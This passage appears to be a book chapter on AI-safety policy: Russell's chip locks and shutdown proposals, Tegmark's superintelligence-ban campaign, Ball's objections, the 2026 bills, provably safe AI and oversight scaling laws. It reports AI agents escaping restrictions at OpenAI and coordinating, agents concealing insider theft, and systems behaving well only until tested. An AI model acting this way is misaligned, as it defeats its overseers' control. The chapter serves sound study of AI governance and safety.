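In his December 2023 statement, Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This would probably fail. The same statement says it is "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from open models, and somebody who can do that could presumably remove the registration and shutdown code too.

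A lock in the chip would be harder to remove. Daily Baltic reports that Russell wants manufacturers to add one during production, an idea he had already put to the Senate in July 2023. Only a few producers can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments could regulate chips far more easily than software. In the simplest version, an authorised developer signs its software with a secret key, and the chip will not run software without a valid signature. If a user alters the software, the signature becomes invalid.

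The signature would have to cover the model's weights as well as the program that runs them, since otherwise a user could load altered weights into an approved program. Because a signature shows only who approved a model, not whether it is safe, Russell preferred a more ambitious version in which software comes with a mathematical proof of its safety. The chip could check the proof before running the software, since checking a proof can be much quicker than finding one. Under either version, many existing chips would still have no lock.

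He also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism. A dangerous model must not be able to decipher the shutdown code, disable it or get rid of it by copying itself. He admitted that such a mechanism would be difficult to build. One of his new worries was that agents might steal inside information and trade on it, which could contribute to a global economic crash. He said agents have so far been naive about hiding such theft but may get better at it.

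In 2021 Russell denied having a "visceral fear" of AI as an existential threat. Four years later he told Whitworth that it felt "quite a lot closer". At a summit in India in November 2026, he asked who would stay in control as agents gained autonomy. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) answered that it might be no one, and reported that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already crossed the line.

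### Who has to find the proof

The main objection to Russell's proposals is that nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never do a particular thing. Testing alone could not meet his standard. If the chance of failure in a year is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent years of operation is

(1 − *p*)^*n*,

and this falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. For a *p* of 1 in 100 million, that means 300 million years without a failure, or a million copies running for 300 years. Even this is too optimistic, since copies of one model share the same flaws and a deceptive system might behave well until the test was over.

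Aircraft makers have a similar difficulty, because regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Instead of flying a billion hours to check, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how those failures could combine. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell explained that AI researchers used to work similarly, assembling systems from components they understood. Deep learning replaced this with networks of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Russell wants AI regulated like aviation, but AI companies lack the method that lets aircraft makers meet their standards. He compared the safety methods that companies used on language models to a nuclear power station that leaks continuously and often explodes.

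Russell told Handelsblatt in January 2026 that developers must prove their systems safe and beneficial, though "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. He agrees that no such proof exists, but argues that developers are responsible for solving this problem. A drug company can't sell an untested medicine on the grounds that testing it is too hard. He also co-authored a 2024 paper on how AI systems might come with guarantees of safety.

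This is a good answer to companies that say the standard is unfair, but it has a drawback that he seldom spells out. Until somebody finds a way to produce the evidence, compulsory certification would effectively ban the most capable systems, and people would lose whatever good those systems could do. Russell told the senators that general-purpose AI could be worth 14 quadrillion dollars. His position makes sense if the risk is anywhere near the 1 in 10 estimate that he attributes to executives, but much less sense if the risk is already tiny.

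It also needs governments willing to enforce it. InternetUA reports that President Trump has dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as fake and argued that any legal restrictions would help China.

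## Max Tegmark's move from mapping futures to campaigning for a ban

Governments are more likely to enforce rules like Russell's if voters demand them, and since ChatGPT's release Tegmark has put much of his effort into creating that demand. In *Life 3.0* he described a dozen futures and asked readers which they wanted. Since March 2023 he has campaigned against the race to superintelligence, calling first for a pause in AI training and then for a ban on developing superintelligence. Until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public wants it, the ban would rule out most of the futures in his book, including those in which people live happily alongside superintelligence.

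### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on AI labs to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Ord and Russell signed it, and Tegmark (2023) reported in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* that it had more than 30,000 signatures by October. He wanted the pause to give governments, researchers and safety methods time to catch up.

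The letter objected to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear unplanned as a model grows. This objection fits language models better than the goal-seeking machines of his book, because it is about how little people understand the systems, whatever the systems' goals. No leading lab paused, and six months would have been short in any case. Tegmark's own research group studies how neural networks produce their answers, and he told senators that much work remained before anyone could reliably understand the most advanced systems.

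Tegmark wrote his October statement for the same series of Senate forums that Russell addressed in December. He sorted AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general-purpose systems that may beat the best people in some fields, and uncontrollable systems, or superintelligence. Superintelligence, he wrote, "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans". *Life 3.0* had treated this as an open question, since in one of its futures people confine a superintelligence and put it to work. He also wanted governments to refuse licences for uncontrollable AI until they were certain they could control it, a condition that his own definition makes impossible to meet.

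Most of his other proposals resembled Russell's: a federal authority, registration of large training runs, and licences only for developers who proved their systems suitable for release. He also wanted audits before training, and legal liability for developers whose general-purpose systems cause harm. He argued that regulation would protect the industry from itself. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years, and he feared that an AI disaster would stall the AI industry in the same way.

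One claim in the statement now looks wrong. Tegmark wrote that refining existing systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined from AI, and that "we do not need more powerful systems" to get them. The models of 2023 could not have disproved Erdős's conjecture or completed a task that takes a person 12 hours. But his middle category allows for machines that surpass the best human minds in some fields, so he can welcome such results and still oppose superintelligence.

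In his 2024 essay "The Hopium Wars", Tegmark disputed the argument that democracies must build powerful AI before China does, a version of which Amodei had recently made. He argued that nobody knew how to control what the winner would build, so the United States and China would both lose to the machines. He thought each country should impose binding safety standards on its own companies for its own protection, and compete to build tools that people can control. His reasoning supports an agreement better than it supports restraint by one side, because a country that holds back is no safer if its rival builds an uncontrollable system anyway.

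The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is much shorter than the pause letter and makes a larger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Ord, Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

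The 2023 letter asked companies to hold off for a few months on work they were about to do. The 2025 statement has no end date, but it covers systems that do not yet exist. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether its conditions had been met, or how. Tegmark has cited a poll in which 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but some of them might still accept superintelligence from a slower, more careful project. The conditions do at least reverse his 2023 definition, because they assume that scientists might one day agree on how to control superintelligence.

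### Two camps

Soon after the statement appeared, Tegmark wrote a post dividing the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so its own company or country should build it first. Camp B believes that nobody should race to build it, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

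Tegmark thought earlier campaigns had hidden the split between the two camps. In May 2023 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which members of both camps could agree to. Tegmark says he personally invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. An employee of one top company told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared the professional consequences, so he offered to collect promises to sign if enough colleagues did the same.

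The division is useful because people who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do, and politicians may not notice. But it combines two questions that can have different answers: whether to build superintelligence, and whether the law should restrain those who try. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for compulsory safety certificates while still leading a company at the front of the race. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, policy director at Tegmark's institute, credits Amodei and Altman with proposing on-site inspectors. He calls this an excellent first step but warns governments not to shield the companies from liability in return.

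The institute now calls its cause "pro-human". It published a Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, and in September Brakel contrasted a "prohuman future" with a "race-to-replace". The label makes it easier to recruit people who care little about extinction but worry about their jobs or children. Opposition to the race has spread across party lines. After a bipartisan Senate briefing that September, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark again asked for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in America.

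### Dean Ball's objections

Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, debated the statement with Tegmark in late 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's recording of the debate, *Superintelligence*, Ball said a ban would need a legal definition, and any definition would also cover machines people would want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, fitted a century of scientific progress into five or ten years, surpassed everyone at law and programming, and begun to speed up AI research. He guessed such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. He thought a ban would, in practice, mean officials allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

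He also thought a ban would create a dangerous monopoly. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, somebody has to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do this, and that group alone would possess the most powerful technology in the world.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would then have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system would not cause these harms. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would not stop a drug that damages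 the kidneys, whereas clinical trials look for all kinds of side effects. Tegmark said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The real figure was about 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States, where an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug, which makes it a stronger example for his argument.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and not a ban, and Tegmark agreed. In his post, Tegmark had described the FDA as a strict ban on medicines that have not passed their trials, so he may see little difference between the two. But if the public remained opposed, a company with excellent evidence of safety could get a licence under his system and still break the prohibition in the 2025 statement. He has also answered the complaint about definitions in two ways. In the post, he compared the statement to early demands for laws against child pornography,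 when people agreed that a ban was needed before experts worked out who counted as a child. In the debate, he said that legislators would never need the definition.

Ball's best reply was that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators set standards for turbine blades, other components and how their makers manage risk, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark answered that governments want to know how often the whole plane fails, and manufacturers can choose how to show it. But AI companies have no way to calculate such a rate, so a strict version of his standards, like Russell's certificates, would for now rule out every powerful system. Tegmark's approach therefore avoids having to define superintelligence but still risks banning useful machines. Somebody would also have to decide which systems need the test. Tegmark suggested testing those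 that "some plausible experts" think could cause harm, a criterion that would be easy to apply too widely.

### Two attempts to write the law

A year later, legislators in Washington and London proposed the kind of law that Ball thought would go wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it.

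| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services |
| What else the bill restricts | All advanced AI development until a new federal department sets rules, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait | Work that improves skills such as hacking or manipulation, and the automation of AI research |
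| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | Forced closure | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The American definition supports Ball. According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the permanent ban would cover any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Tegmark's statement set a much higher threshold, the ability to outperform everyone at almost everything. A system that matched people at law, programming and mathematics but couldn't run a café could meet the American definition without meeting Tegmark's.

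The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that one trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns breaking into computers. The sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to existing models. The bill may cover today's models partly on purpose, since Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced development. But the ban would remain in force after the pause, which would end once a regulator had written its rules.

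ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* comes closer to what Tegmark recommended in the debate, because it defines superintelligence by the damage it could do and mentions no level of intelligence. A program that proved every theorem in mathematics would be legal if it posed no threat to the state. To stop development before a machine can defeat the army, the draft also restricts abilities that lead towards that point, including many used in ordinary commerce. One is the ability to earn, without meaningful human direction, enough money to acquire staff or equipment. A developer who deliberately trained an agent to run a profitable café and hire its own waiters could therefore be committing a crime, and the draft explicitly rules out good intentions as a defence.

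Security software raises the same difficulty. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and find the weak points, and an AI agent that does this well without supervision could also break into systems without permission. The draft counts work as a step towards superintelligence if it is designed to make an agent noticeably better at such attacks. A narrower law might allow this work under licence. That would again involve a regulator, which Tegmark wants, but also an approved group, which Ball fears.

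Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the American bill unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it. Unexpectedly, current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who gave their names, whereas a year earlier Tegmark's informant had been afraid to sign a statement with no legal force.

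Casar now favours a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. According to Reason, he told a podcast that the bill might even attract Republicans. Brakel's statement also asks countries to press companies to limit this practice immediately, until research has made it safe. Even with this narrower aim, legislators would have to define how much AI help is too much, because AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that build it.

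*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They also want him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government said the bill was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law without government support. Sobel seems to accept this, since he has presented the bill as a way to make the government face the threat.

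### What 2026 did to both arguments

Much of the machine that Ball expected by about 2030 existed by the end of 2026. AI proved major theorems that year, although many mathematical problems remain unsolved. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Ball's date was too cautious, but that makes his point about definitions more pressing. In the debate he could only describe an imaginary system, whereas a law like the American bill would now ban systems that scientists already use.

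His expectation that such systems would arrive without the dangers Tegmark describes is harder to judge. No AI has tried to overthrow a government. But according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office is campaigning for the bill and chose the most alarming messages to quote.

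During the debate Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the government. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, a thousandth of Ord's estimate, though he later said he had made up the number on the spot because he found such estimates unserious. His reassurance does not cover cases like the OpenAI incident, which began inside the company, because withholding a model from release does not contain agents that escape while their developer is using them.

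The same incident is awkward for Tegmark, because a regulator modelled on the FDA acts mainly before a product goes on sale. Like Russell's comparison with aircraft, this approach misses the danger from agents still in the laboratory. His 2023 proposals partly addressed this by calling for audits before training began, but in the debate he mostly described what a company must show before it can sell a system. Both bills apply to development as well as sale, so they cover this danger better than his analogy does.

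The British draft would prevent any approved group in Britain from having a monopoly, in a way that neither man suggested. It applies to the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence either. If Parliament passed it, nobody in Britain could legally build a superintelligence to study it, though other countries still could. Tegmark's statement raises a similar problem, because scientists would need some way to learn about superintelligence without building it before they could agree that it is safe to develop. As one way to do this, his technical papers propose requiring a mathematical proof of a system's safety.

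Ball's fear of concentrated power also applies to the present race, which only a handful of companies can afford to enter. His objection would be stronger if the alternative to a ban were a market with hundreds of competitors. A ban might move power from companies to governments, which could be better or worse depending on the governments.

### What he kept

Tegmark has never opposed AI in general. In 2023 he complained that headlines about the pause letter had missed its demand to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Two years later he was still enthusiastic about self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects binding standards to push companies towards powerful tools that do science and cure diseases without escaping human control. Ball thinks regulation would deprive humanity of many wonderful possibilities,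 and Bostrom has also come to worry about too much caution. If tools can provide most of those benefits, a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little. But some of the most valuable work, such as running a long research project, may need an agent that makes its own decisions for weeks at a time, and it is unclear whether Tegmark would call that a tool.

Tegmark also still describes the risk as coming from AI that pursues its own goals. In an October 2026 interview reported by InternetUA, he called superintelligence a new species because it could preserve itself, make copies and eventually build robot factories. In his example, robots set out to cover California with data centres, but houses are in the way. When people resist, the robots treat them as an obstacle, and a conflict follows even though the robots never meant to harm anyone.

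Language models have given him new examples. He told the interviewer that agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had discovered one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and quarrelled. On 13 November his Future of Life Institute released a podcast on the subject, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. The messages from OpenAI's agents that Sanders's office published, such as "We should obey collective", sound like messages between members of a society, but they also sound like science fiction, which these models were trained on in large quantities. The wording is therefore weak evidence of the agents' goals. The fact that the agents got past their restrictions is better evidence of danger, whatever the reason.

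In his Senate statement and his post on the two camps, Tegmark explains his campaign by blaming the AI companies, and he does not describe a change of mind. In 2023 he wrote that the leading companies had made superintelligence their stated goal, and that competition for profit was driving them towards it at the expense of safety. When he asked readers in 2017 which future they preferred, he could assume that they had time to discuss it. On this account, he began to campaign because a few companies were about to choose the future for everyone. Language models matter here mainly because they made the race profitable and nobody could explain how they worked.

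Tegmark now believes that ordinary safety standards would be enough to stop AI development short of superintelligence, without the Orwellian state or the retreat from technology in his 2017 scenarios. The British draft gives this some support, since it would require large suppliers of AI computing power only to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use, which is far less than an Orwellian state would demand. But a ban would become harder to enforce if better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, as Ord's figures suggest. A system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would then take about 400 in five years. Governments could fairly easily monitor the few companies that own 100,000 chips, but to keep a ban in place they would eventually have to monitor everyone who owns 400.

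## Max Tegmark's proposals for provably safe AI and for measuring loss-of-control risk

Alongside his campaign for a ban, Tegmark has since 2023 co-written papers on how developers might prove that an AI system will never do certain things, and on how to estimate the chance of losing control of it. Dean Ball told Tegmark that nobody can prove a negative, but mathematicians do, as when Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number.

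### A program that carries its own proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling AI on the fact that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Bostrom had used earlier work by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, in his account of instrumental convergence.

In their plan, people write a specification, a precise statement of what a piece of software must and must not do. An AI then writes the software and a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. Computer scientists call such software proof-carrying code. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is easy. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of code. So people would not have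 to understand the AI, its software or its proof, as long as they understood the specification and trusted the checker.

For a small invented example, suppose a hospital wants a pump that never gives a patient more than 10 units of a painkiller in a day. The specification is that *t*, the total delivered since midnight, never exceeds 10. The AI writes a program that sets *t* to 0 at midnight. When a request for *r* units arrives, the program delivers *r* or 10 − *t*, whichever is smaller, and adds that amount to *t*. The AI also writes a proof:

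1. At midnight *t* is 0, which does not exceed 10.
2. If *t* does not exceed 10 before a request, the pump delivers at most 10 − *t*, so the new total is at most *t* + (10 − *t*) = 10.
3. Therefore *t* never exceeds 10.

The checker confirms that step 2 follows from the program by the rules of arithmetic and that step 3 follows from the first two steps by induction, which requires no knowledge of medicine. The proof covers every sequence of requests, including those from an AI that is trying to kill the patient, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

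The proof does not rule out mistakes in the specification, though, and this specification has a serious one. It allows the pump to deliver 10 units just before midnight and another 10 just after, so a patient could get a double dose within minutes even though the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, as it had at finding moves in Go. They pointed out that an AI has far fewer candidates to search if it can break a problem into parts, as human programmers do. A single search through 2⁴⁰ candidate proofs covers about a trillion possibilities, but two separate searches through 2²⁰ candidates cover only about two million in total.

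More controversially, they thought the software people finally used would generally not be a neural network, because the inside of a language model is too messy to verify. In their view, neural networks are valuable because they learn well, but once a network has learned a good method, ordinary software can carry it out just as efficiently. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the paper, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool then wrote out the network's method as a short program. They proved that the program adds every pair of numbers correctly, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

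Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips that run only software with a valid proof, because a proof protects nobody if computers will also run software without one. Their proposal resembles the lock Russell has proposed, and they wanted similar controls on drones and on the machines that make DNA. They used an example from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, each machine involved would need a proof of safety before it acted. Chips could also stop working after a set date, outside an approved place or without a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator. Once such chips were standard, a ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce.

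The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities at human level or above. The argument for "only" relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find that way. But a proof can exist that nobody is able to find. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the only proof that none of them is dangerous might be too long to write down. So the argument is a good reason to design systems that are easy to verify, but it does not show that every unverified system is unsafe.

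### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the idea into a framework that also allows for guarantees weaker than a proof. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio were among the co-authors, and they credit the Bletchley summit with making them aware of how similar their plans were. The framework has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the developers are about it.
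- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the hospital pump, a world model would describe how the drug builds up in a patient's blood. The specification could then require the drug's level in the blood to stay below a toxic threshold, and the verifier would have to show that the program meets this requirement for every sequence of requests. Verification would reveal the midnight mistake, because the specification now covers what happens to the patient and not just what the pump counts.

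Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Simulator learned from data, which nobody can interpret | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
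| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, but also looking inside the system |
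| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

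The numbers are not comparable across columns. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher, whereas companies today rely mostly on tests. Developers can mix levels within one system, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The world model can list a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of it.

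Even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will stay safe with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If the chance of failure at each step (*ε*) is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failure is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup that can take over safely.

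Russell's own research appears in the paper as one way to write a specification. A developer might prove that a machine benefits a person in a game where only the person knows what they want, which is the idea behind Russell's off-switch game. But according to the paper, even unlimited data about a person's behaviour often fits several different sets of preferences.

### Objections from engineers

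A proof applies to a description of a machine, and the actual machine may not match that description. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an online post from 2024, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

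Proving safety is even harder in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, a verifier would need to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that requiring proof that the products of DNA machines are safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

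One reader of Dickson's post replied that Dickson was criticizing a stronger proposal than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper suggests DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens and a way to compare sequences, not a simulation of the human body. This proposal is sensible and could be useful soon, but it might not stop the attack in the Center for AI Safety's example, because a virus designed by AI may not be on any list of known pathogens.

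Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI could cause a disaster with a model that was accurate for only one plan, while a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every plan the AI might try.

They reply more persuasively that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. But regulators can question an assumption that a developer has written down, and they have much less to question when a company reports only that its system passed the company's tests.

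An older objection is weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised", but a blocked tube is a more likely problem for a hospital pump than new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

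Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small neural network, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for present verification tools. The tools also can't treat those numbers as exact, because computers round them and the rounding sometimes causes errors. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that verifying a language model directly is unrealistic, so they want to replace it with ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software could compete at the tasks machine learning does best. The binary addition example doesn't settle this, since programmers knew how to write an adding program long before neural networks existed. Nobody has written an ordinary program that converses as well as ChatGPT. Tegmark thinks that most of a language model's numbers store facts, and that the part that needs a proof may be fairly small.

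A second way around the problem is to leave the network unverified and require a proof for each action it proposes. The painkiller pump works like this, because its program limits the dose no matter who requests it. This approach is promising for controlling an AI that can affect the world in only a few ways, such as opening a valve, but much less so for an agent that can send emails, because there is no formal test for whether an email will harm somebody.

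### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to verify software by itself but might soon be. Two years later Tegmark and a larger group measured its progress in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025). They gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On a simpler Dafny test, where the models only had to complete the proof, the best result rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

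In early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in the language Lean and then proved the new version correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *Lean* (2026) that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. The theorem, which he reproduces in later slides, is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than about a gigabyte returns exactly the same file. This guarantee covers more files than anyone could ever test. But a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it, could satisfy the same theorem. The AI's version also had to pass zlib's ordinary tests, so the proof did not replace testing.

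In June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean version of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Some of the code was a mess, but people did not have to follow it to trust the result, because Lean has a small core program that checks each step, no matter who wrote it. Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) call Lean a natural fit for mathematics done with AI for this reason. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted that people would be able to trust a proof in this way, without understanding it or trusting the AI that wrote it.

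Dickson's prediction has held up as well. He had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the hard parts. Erdős stated his conjecture precisely enough for mathematicians to agree on what would disprove it, but no one has defined AI safety that precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which expresses what people want but is too imprecise for a verifier to check.

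Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and looking for cases where two versions conflict. A present-day model would probably detect that the painkiller pump allows a double dose at midnight. But someone still has to decide whether a formal definition captures what people meant. If they leave that to the AI as well, they again have to trust it, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. This decision is harder for broad terms such as "harm" or "control", because people disagree about what they mean.

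Proofs that are easy to produce are therefore most useful where the specification is already clear, as in computer security. Tegmark and Omohundro had named encrypted messaging as one of the first things worth verifying. In April 2026 Signal and two partners announced a project to verify the messaging service's protocol and software in Lean. De Moura says Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people. If projects like this succeed, an AI that tried to spread across the internet, as in Ord's takeover scenario, would find fewer insecure computers. This would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to define safe AI.

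### Estimating the odds with games

Most AI systems have not been proven safe, and companies hope to control powerful ones partly by having weaker, trusted AI supervise them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark (the senior author) and colleagues tried to calculate how often this would work. They treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer, the Guard, and a stronger system that tries to get past it, Houdini.

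They rated the players with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points weaker than its opponent wins about 9 per cent of games, and one that is 800 points weaker wins about 1 per cent.

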